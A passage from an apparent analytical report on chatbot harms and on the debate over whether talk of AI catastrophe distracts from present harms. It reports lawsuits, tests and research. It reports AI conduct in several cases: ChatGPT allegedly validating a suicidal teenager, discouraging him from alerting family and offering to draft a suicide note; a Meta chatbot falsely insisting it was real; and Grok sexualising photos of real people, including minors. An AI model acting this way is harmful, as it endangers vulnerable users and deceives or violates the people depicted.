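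Character.AI's chief executive said that "the safety of our community has remained a priority" when announcing the result of the company's bankruptcy auction, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A coalition of American states had objected to the sale in November. They told the court that users had disclosed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in their chats, and that the contract does not require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or deletion requests once the sale closes. The states counted more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million with a declared age under 18, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, but teenagers who signed up with an adult's birth date might well miss out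 on that protection.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By the following March he was telling the chatbot that it was his only friend, apart perhaps from his brother. PolitiFact quotes part of the reply from court records: "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." Carlton, policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, says Adam was by then spending four hours a day with ChatGPT. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Carlton was a technical expert on both their suit and Garcia's, so she knows the cases well but is not a neutral source.

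OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to send people in distress to crisis lines, and its terms of use prohibited using the product for suicide or self-harm. The Raines allege that ChatGPT nevertheless validated whatever Adam said, gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one stepped in.

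OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied responsibility. It said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that the family had quoted selected passages that needed more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check that last claim. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI also attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use".

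"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in that list. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users, so it must have expected some. Before Adam died, it had also written in a research report that users might form social relationships with the AI, "reducing their need for human interaction". The point about his earlier risk factors is much stronger, because a boy already in danger might have died without ChatGPT. But a company can make an existing danger worse, and the family doesn't have to show that Adam was well when he started using ChatGPT.

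The two sides' accounts of the transcripts are less contradictory than they sound. A chatbot can recommend a hotline a hundred times over seven months and still write the passages that the Raines quote. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, which would leave people who have the longest conversations with the least protection. That doesn't settle what happened to Adam, but it makes the family's account more plausible.

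The case has not reached a verdict. In December 2026 a group of families suing OpenAI were before a San Francisco court, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten months after his death. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) gives that date and reports that a woman with epilepsy died about a day earlier. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her medicine.

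### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

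Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also admitted enforcing its rules inconsistently. Within weeks it promised to train its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm or engage them in romance. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Semafor reports that Meta later said it would notify parents whose child discusses self-harm with its chatbot. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rates Meta's assistant an "Unacceptable Risk" on the website of its *Youth AI Safety Institute*.

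Meta's document is the best evidence in the four cases of what a company decided, because the company wrote the decision down. People at Meta checked how a chatbot would treat children and then approved romantic conversations with them. The problem therefore came from the safeguard itself, rather than from the lack of checks that critics often complain about. The document doesn't show how many children had such conversations or how the conversations affected them.

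The same day, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose mind had declined after a stroke. He fell and was fatally injured on his way to New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real and given him an address. His case can be explained without a theory of emotional dependence, since the chatbot told him something false and he acted on it.

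### Grok and pictures of real people

In the last days of 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found they could reply to someone's photograph and ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to put that person in a bikini or less. Grok often did so and posted the result in public. Women discovered altered pictures of themselves under their own posts, and some altered pictures showed minors. xAI's published rules for users already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but its software didn't enforce them.

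Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office said had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later X said it would block Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot for a time, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. On 27 January Common Sense Media said it had found Grok unsafe for teenagers.

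The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that roughly 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, or about 190 a minute, and that some 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group wasn't a neutral observer, because X had sued it in 2023. Its count of sexualised images also included people in swimwear, and because the researchers did not analyse the prompts, they couldn't tell how many images came from photographs of real people. The number of people whom Grok undressed is therefore smaller than 3 million, perhaps much smaller.

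Even so, causation is much easier to establish here than in the two deaths. A woman whose altered photograph appears under her own name has already been harmed, whatever else was going on in her life. The company can say that a user asked for the picture, as platforms usually do, but the company's image generator made it.

The critics' charge fits the Grok episode most closely. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter and launched xAI with a theory of how to make AI safe, yet nothing in the company's safety framework, then four months old, would have stopped the release. X announced a technical block within about two weeks of governments complaining. Work on superintelligence probably had not left too few staff to build the block earlier.

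### How many users are in distress

There are now many lawsuits over such harm. Seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents families, filed three more suits in one day (Tech Justice Law, 2026). One concerned Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, whose father told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" had come up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Eight American states also sued that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Lawsuits can't show how common such harm is, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and pick the ones with the worst transcripts.

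The best figures on frequency are still OpenAI's estimates from October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Each week, an estimated 0.15 per cent of them, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

NPR got 1.35 million for suicidal planning by using a later total of 900 million users, according to Hindustan Times, and by assuming that the share had not changed since OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also said that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so a small change in its method could change the result a lot. Outsiders can't check the estimate because OpenAI defined the signs, built the software that looks for them and holds the conversations. A yearly total can't be worked out from the weekly figure alone. It would be 1.2 million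 if the same people came back every week, and more than 60 million if they were different people each week.

These numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because a product with 800 million weekly users will have many suicidal users even if it harms no one. In 2023 a large US government survey found that 1.4 per cent of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. If ChatGPT's users were like those adults, and each person with a plan mentioned it to ChatGPT in five or six weeks of the year, about 0.15 per cent of users would mention one in any given week, even with no effect from the chatbot. This calculation is crude, since ChatGPT's users are spread around the world and most suicidal people probably don't tell a chatbot. It shows only that OpenAI's figure is compatible with a harmless product. The figure is also compatible with a harmful product, or with one that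 talks people out of suicide.

Around nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die this way each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. A long list of users who died by suicide is therefore weak evidence against the product. Transcripts are better evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote to a particular person and when.

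Counting cases can't settle whether chatbots cause these harms, but an experiment could help. OpenAI already gives new versions of ChatGPT to a small share of users before a launch. If it chose those users at random, it could compare how often they and users of the old version show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis. An increase under one version would be hard to attribute to anything else. The flattering update of April 2025 would have been a good candidate for such a test. Finding out whether people would be better off without any chatbot would require a comparison group that doesn't use one.

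The estimate does show how many people the safeguards matter for. OpenAI itself estimates that it has more than a million suicidal users a week, so it can't say they are too rare to design for.

### A four-week trial of chatbots and loneliness

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published one of the few randomised trials of how chatbots affect their users. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues recruited 981 adults, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, how much they saw other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

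The differences between the assigned groups were fairly small and mixed. People using the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those using text, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. People told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked freely, but tended to be less dependent.

The trial's most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so long conversations may have made people lonely, or people who were becoming lonely may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group that stayed off chatbots, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month is better or worse than not using it.

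The trial also covered much lighter use than the cases in the lawsuits. The average participant spent a little over five minutes a day with the chatbot. Adam Raine spent about four hours a day, according to Carlton, and the states' filing puts the average for Character.AI's users at 120 minutes. The participants were adults, and the trial ended before the flattering update. Its finding of modest effects is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is little evidence of how chatbots affect a teenager who uses one for hours into the night.

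In a companion study, OpenAI used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare overall and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. This fits the 0.15 per cent figure and explains why an average can look healthy when a few people are doing badly. PolitiFact describes an audit of 59 language models by researchers at the University of California, Davis, which found that the models' expressions of intimacy towards users rose rapidly in mid-2024, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4o. The audit did not measure how users felt afterwards.

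### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features that it switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The company promised stronger protections, including more kinds of alerts to parents, and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. Common Sense Media, which had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer, repeated the tests after the launch. On 7 October its research arm rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

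Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. Of these, 390 different prompts dealt with mental health, and three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or at least general medical help. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to offer any of these in more than one in four such cases. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* gives the results for replies to prompts that called for help:

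| What ChatGPT's reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Pointed to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed that users under 18 saw more hotline information during the period. Both findings could be right, since the institute counted replies to prompts its staff had written, while OpenAI counted what real teenagers saw. The institute also did not count "tell a trusted adult" as a crisis resource, so part of the decline it found may reflect a decision to send teenagers to people they know. Some psychiatrists might approve of that, but it would be poor advice for a child who has no such adult, like one of the testers' characters, a 14-year-old living with an abusive father.

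The alerts to parents caused the sharpest disagreement. The institute's staff created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Older test accounts, which had discussed such subjects for weeks, produced four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

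OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, so much of the testing had happened too early. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but its note doesn't give the numbers. That weakens its conclusion about history, because the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks and OpenAI's explanation would also account for that result. Leaving new accounts linked for a day before starting the conversations would have been a better test.

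However, OpenAI updated a help page to mention the three-hour wait only after the institute had tested the feature, so the page gave no warning to a family that linked accounts in August and assumed the alerts were on. OpenAI employees also review each flagged conversation before the company tells a parent. A press release from Safe on Social, a company that works with schools on online safety, compares the feature to a smoke alarm that takes three hours to warm up (ACCESS Newswire, 2026).

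Some of the dispute is about what a safeguard is meant to do. Parents can set hours during which ChatGPT acts as a tutor, but a teenager can get the finished homework by deleting a short prefix from a message. The institute considers this a failure, while *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it deliberate. Testers using accounts registered to adults also told ChatGPT they were 13, and it acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version. OpenAI said it relies on several signals instead of a stated age and may need up to two weeks, during which it adds some weaker protections. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that he saw the launch as a marketing exercise to persuade parents that the chatbot is safer. This is the broader argument that safety talk serves companies' reputations, applied to one product. The homework case fits that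 argument poorly because OpenAI's help page accurately describes the feature.

The report's two rounds of testing were weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences. The institute did not measure how often its scorers agreed with each other, and it tested only accounts in the San Francisco area. In its tests, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. In one conversation it recognised signs of physical danger from an eating disorder and told the user to tell her mother and see a doctor. The institute's funders include AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, so any bias would more likely have favoured OpenAI.

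Other companies' chatbots have similar problems. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford psychiatrists had tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. All four had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still consistently failed to recognise other mental-health conditions that affect young people.

### Should teenagers have chatbots at all?

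OpenAI argues that young people should use chatbots, with safeguards such as break reminders and time limits set by parents. It says they will be less prepared for adult life if they don't practise with the technology. Lauren Jonas, who leads its work on young users, told Semafor that "AI is not social media" and that teenagers use it mainly for schoolwork. OpenAI's figures partly support her. It says the average teenager spends less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that under 2 per cent of teenage users spent more than three hours at a stretch. But as Safe on Social put it in a press release, "We don't judge a lifeguard by how many swimmers were fine." Under 2 per cent could still mean nearly 20,000 people for every million teenage users, and the safeguards exist for them.

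Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and asks each user for a birthday showing they are over 18. It says it also looks for users who mention in conversation that they are younger, and closes their accounts if it confirms this. A 13-year-old who told Claude her age should therefore lose access, whereas the institute's testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and stayed in the adult version. The rule probably costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and OpenAI has a large consumer audience.

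An age limit is also easy to evade. A child who enters a false birthday gets a chatbot designed for adults, with no parental alerts and no special rules about romance or dependence. OpenAI can argue that its approach at least gives some protection to teenagers who give their real age, while Anthropic can argue that it gives parents no false assurance because it never tells them the product is suitable for their children.

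Neither policy will keep teenagers away from chatbots in general. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86 per cent used AI and more than four in ten had never talked about AI safety with a parent or guardian. Forty per cent of the children mentioned using ChatGPT, which OpenAI's terms forbid for anyone under 13.

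## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The injuries described in the lawsuits happened while AI companies were warning about extinction. The timing alone does not establish the 2023 claim by Meredith Whittaker, Deborah Raji and *Nature* that the warnings drew attention away from the injuries. If they did, there should be signs of it in public opinion, press coverage, grants, research or legislation. The evidence ranges from a large experiment to counts of Twitter followers.

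### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, describe three online experiments on public opinion. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all Americans except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

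Three groups of participants each read five headlines with opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about harms that AI does now, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits on numerical scales. The first experiment asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. The second asked how likely each was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third asked all of these questions.

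On the whole, people who read headlines warning of extinction from AI did not rate immediate harms lower than people who read nothing, as they would if such warnings crowded out other worries. The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third. In the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read, and about as serious if they happened.

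One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The third experiment deserves more weight because it had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and each rated every statement rather than one of each kind. Still, the paper's title is more definite than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi themselves call mixed on this point.

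A headline experiment also leaves a lot out. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has heard about extinction for years. Rating scales let a worried person rate every risk highly, while newspapers and legislatures have to choose which issues to address. Some participants in the first two experiments also ranked the outcomes, which comes closer to a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi judge the distraction claim on the ratings. The immediate harms that worried people most were bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the results reveal little about how the public views chatbots' effects on lonely users. Nobody read a warning signed by the head of a company, so the experiments can't show whether such a warning makes that company's product seem safer.

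Hoes made the suitably modest claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

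Specialists also seem able to hold both kinds of worry. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to the chatbot cases, came eighth among these concerns but only twentieth when experts rated severity. Critics might take the low severity rating as a sign that talk of catastrophe has distracted experts, but it could also mean that experts think each case of overreliance does less damage than a cyberattack. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

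Some campaigners want the public to care about extinction but can't get it to. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. According to the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, also titled *From catastrophic to concrete*, concern rises when the message is about nearby harms such as disruption to jobs. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise people, so they have a practical reason to get this right. If they have, talk of extinction probably doesn't draw much public attention away from present harms.

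### Arvind Narayanan changes his mind

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in May 2023. When the Zurich paper came out in April 2025, he called it a good opportunity to admit that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He added that he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out and had said so in talks and on podcasts.

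Narayanan separated two worries that people call "distraction". One is about the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied. The other is about the coalitions of advocates who influence policy, where one camp could take the meetings, money and legislators' goodwill that the other needs. He didn't think this had happened either. He wrote that since President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, there had been many examples of the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions benefiting from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

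That order is a good example. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, as people worried about catastrophe had wanted, and it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, whose research had exposed the errors in face analysis programs, called it "quite comprehensive".

A clearer case came after Narayanan wrote, in the summer of 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. The ban would have blocked laws on superintelligence as well as laws on chatbots, and both groups that worry about catastrophe and groups that campaign for children's safety online opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise but abandoned it because she thought it would not protect children well enough. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes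 to 1, and concern about present harms had helped preserve the states' power to legislate about catastrophe.

Some people who worry about catastrophe think being grouped with the critics has hurt them more than it has hurt the critics. They complain that conservatives came to hear "AI safety" as a demand for political correctness, and so stopped listening to warnings about loss of control. Nobody has measured this either, but it would explain why the American and British governments both moved away from the word "safety" in 2025.

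### Newspapers, search engines and foundations

Catastrophe makes up a small part of what journalists write about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts a worldwide sample of news articles by the risks they mention. About half covered risks to society, a third covered legal matters and rights, and 7 per cent covered existential risk. Even if every article on existential risk had displaced one about something else, which is unlikely, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen. However, a count of articles does not measure prominence, and an extinction warning on the front page may matter more than a dozen reports inside.

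Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an OpenAI model to find articles reporting harm from AI and sort the harms into seven categories. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as growing inequality, appeared in 25 to 45 per cent of the articles, depending on the country. Malicious use appeared in 31 to 39 per cent. About a fifth of American articles fell into the category for failures of AI systems, which included both warnings of extinction and complaints about ChatGPT's crude guardrails.

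The least-covered category, at 9.3 per cent, was for people who rely on AI too much, use it unsafely or lose their independence to it. So the press paid little attention to the kind of harm in the chatbot lawsuits. But the categories that received far more coverage were mostly about present harm, and there was less to report because Megan Garcia did not sue Character.AI until the last month that Allaham and colleagues covered. They also give shares only for the whole period, so their figures can't show whether any category's share fell after the open letters of 2023. And they could collect fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls.

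Late in 2023 an AI governance researcher, whose own work was closer to the catastrophe side, tried to measure whether attention had moved away from present harms, partly by using Google searches. People searched more for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" after that spring's warnings than before them, and the same was true of most of the organisations that work on present harms. The researcher also used a statistical model to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in each of the other topics, allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in extinction rose, searches for copyright fell somewhat and searches for "AI ethics" fell very slightly, while searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose.

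The model assumes that nothing else drives both kinds of search, which can hardly be true, and "copyright" covers much besides AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper that criticizes the distraction argument premise by premise, identifies ChatGPT as the obvious confounder. ChatGPT made people more interested in AI, which probably led to more investment, more concern about extinction and more interest in everything else about AI. Rising searches for "AI ethics" therefore don't prove that talk of extinction helped, but they do make it hard to argue that it did much damage.

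Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender also gained Twitter followers in sudden jumps around the time AI extinction risk was in the news. Journalists covering a frightening warning usually need someone to dispute it, and these critics were available.

Grants are better evidence because they cost the giver money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harm. In October 2025 a group of ten, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, pledged $500 million over five years to give the public more say in how AI develops.

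Grants can lag behind opinion, and these might have grown faster without talk of extinction. The largest donor to work on catastrophic risk, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so a grant for research on loss of control has probably displaced something like malaria nets more often than an audit of face recognition.

The researcher who collected the 2023 figures came to doubt that the argument about distraction was worth having. If the risk of extinction is negligible, any attention it gets is wasted, whether or not that attention would otherwise have gone to bias. If the risk is one in ten, it deserves a good deal of attention, even if other causes get somewhat less. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore keep disagreeing about the distraction, however good the search data become.

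### What researchers publish

The critics' account at first seems to fit research better. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability. The companies concentrated on training models to behave and testing them before release, and left research on bias mostly to the universities.

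Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false statements. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers matched. They found six company papers on how AI influences people's behaviour, and none in the whole collection on addiction or on relationships with chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues give two reasons. Companies have little incentive to publish bad news about their products, and concern with existential risk has led the field to look for danger in the abilities a model might develop on its own, rather than in how people use it. Both are plausible, but Strauss and colleagues don't test either. Commercial incentives alone would be enough, because even a company with no concern about superintelligence would hesitate to publish a study showing that its chatbot makes people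 lonely, since plaintiffs would use it in court.

The universities' figure was only 6 per cent. Academics have no chatbot to protect, so something else must also hold them back, and Strauss and colleagues point out that companies keep the records of conversations between users and chatbots. Comparing companies would be one way to separate the explanations. Meta's leaders have mostly played down the risk of extinction, while Anthropic's have stressed it. If belief in that risk causes the neglect, a larger share of Meta's published research than of Anthropic's should be about its products' effects, but Strauss and colleagues don't break down their figures on risky uses by company.

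The word search also misses papers about loneliness or emotional reliance unless they use a term on its behaviour list, such as "sycophancy", "addictive" or "persuasion". OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their trial of chatbots and loneliness in March 2025, the last month of the sample. The collection also leaves out system cards, where OpenAI began reporting its tests for emotional reliance later that year.

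In November 2026, Silva published a much larger count in *Whose Safety?*, classifying 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to AI safety, AI ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model rechecked samples, and a human settled disagreements between the two models. Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly, as work on making highly capable systems safe from misalignment, misuse and loss of control, because that is roughly what the companies' safety frameworks cover.

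Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, and overtook ethics papers that year. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, or from just under 5 per cent to 6 per cent. Safety's share therefore grew mostly at the expense of papers about neither subject. Excluding the three conferences devoted to ethics, the gap in 2025 was wider, with safety at 6.4 per cent and ethics at 4.2 per cent. A critic can still say that ethics would have grown faster without the rise in safety papers, and counting papers cannot disprove that.

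Silva's main subject is race. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in the abstract and none names Black communities. Of 254 papers from either field that focus on race, three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Papers rarely use that vocabulary even when a safety measure causes the harm, as when a filter for toxic language wrongly flags African American English. Some of the separation comes from the definitions, because the model was instructed to class most work on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and relies on measures that don't depend on the label, such as the words an abstract uses for the harm. Eleven per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

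These figures support the critics' claim about definitions better than their claim about attention. The field called AI safety is growing fast but rarely studies people, so someone who reads that AI safety research is booming may wrongly assume that research on harm to users is booming too. The companies' frameworks have the same limits, although Silva found two exceptions. The chip maker Nvidia's framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and the Canadian AI company Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use.

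Catastrophe hardly appears in the papers either. About a third of the safety papers are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Most of the rest are about attacking models to find their weaknesses or training them to behave. Only 28 papers, 1.3 per cent, are about models that deceive their makers, ways to control such models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Silva left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where more of that work appears. Even so, fear of extinction can't have pushed much out of these conferences when so few of the papers are about it. A good part of the safety research that did grow also helps companies sell chatbots that follow instructions.

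### Four bills in California

Silva also writes that political attention has moved from harm to the public to preventing catastrophe, and cites new laws in California and New York. Governments have sometimes given catastrophe priority. At the summit on AI safety that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to loss of control or mass harm, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were already dealing with the rest. During the summit the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, insisted on addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen quotes the speech to complain that even she tied policy to "safe AI".

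California's legislation is a better test than speeches of whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. Within about a year, the legislature passed two bills about catastrophe and two about chatbots, and Governor Gavin Newsom decided whether to sign each one.

| Bill | Harm it counted | Main duties | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting on its own | A safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, outside audits, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed |
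| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | A published safety framework, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Signed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content for minors, mistaking a chatbot for a person | A published procedure for suicidal users, and reminders and limits on sexual content for minors | Signed |
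| AB 1064 (2025) | Self-harm, eating disorders, drug use and sexual conversations involving children | No companion chatbots for children unless they are not foreseeably capable of such harm | Vetoed |

OpenAI's legal framework for California uses a threshold from SB 53. That law applies to companies that train models with an extremely large amount of computing power, and most of its duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 243 has no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it also applies to small companies with small models. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while SB 243 gives injured users a new right to sue for at least $1,000 per violation. California legislators passed both laws in the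 same session, although the critics' theory predicts that concern about superintelligence would have distracted them from chatbot harms.

The two bills became law on 29 September and 13 October 2025. Newsom also vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October, for a stated reason unrelated to catastrophe. He said he supported the bill's aim but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might ban minors from these products altogether. If any bill took its place, it was SB 243, a milder bill on the same subject. Several children's groups, including Common Sense Media, had withdrawn their support from SB 243 because late amendments had weakened it.

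How much a bill would have restricted companies predicts its fate better than the kind of harm it addressed. Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly makes large labs publish and follow the kind of framework they already had, and SB 243, which makes companies write down a procedure for suicidal users and remind young users every three hours to take a break. He vetoed SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market, and AB 1064, which could have kept a chatbot away from children. He said SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it applied only to the largest models. Four decisions by one governor are a small sample, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only catastrophic risks get laws.

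None of the four bills would have done much for the widower. SB 243 might make his chatbot tell him that it isn't human, but he already knows that, and its reminders to take a break are for minors. Legislators could have left him out without putting superintelligence first, because lonely adults who like a product are a less urgent case than children who die.

### Who lobbied for what

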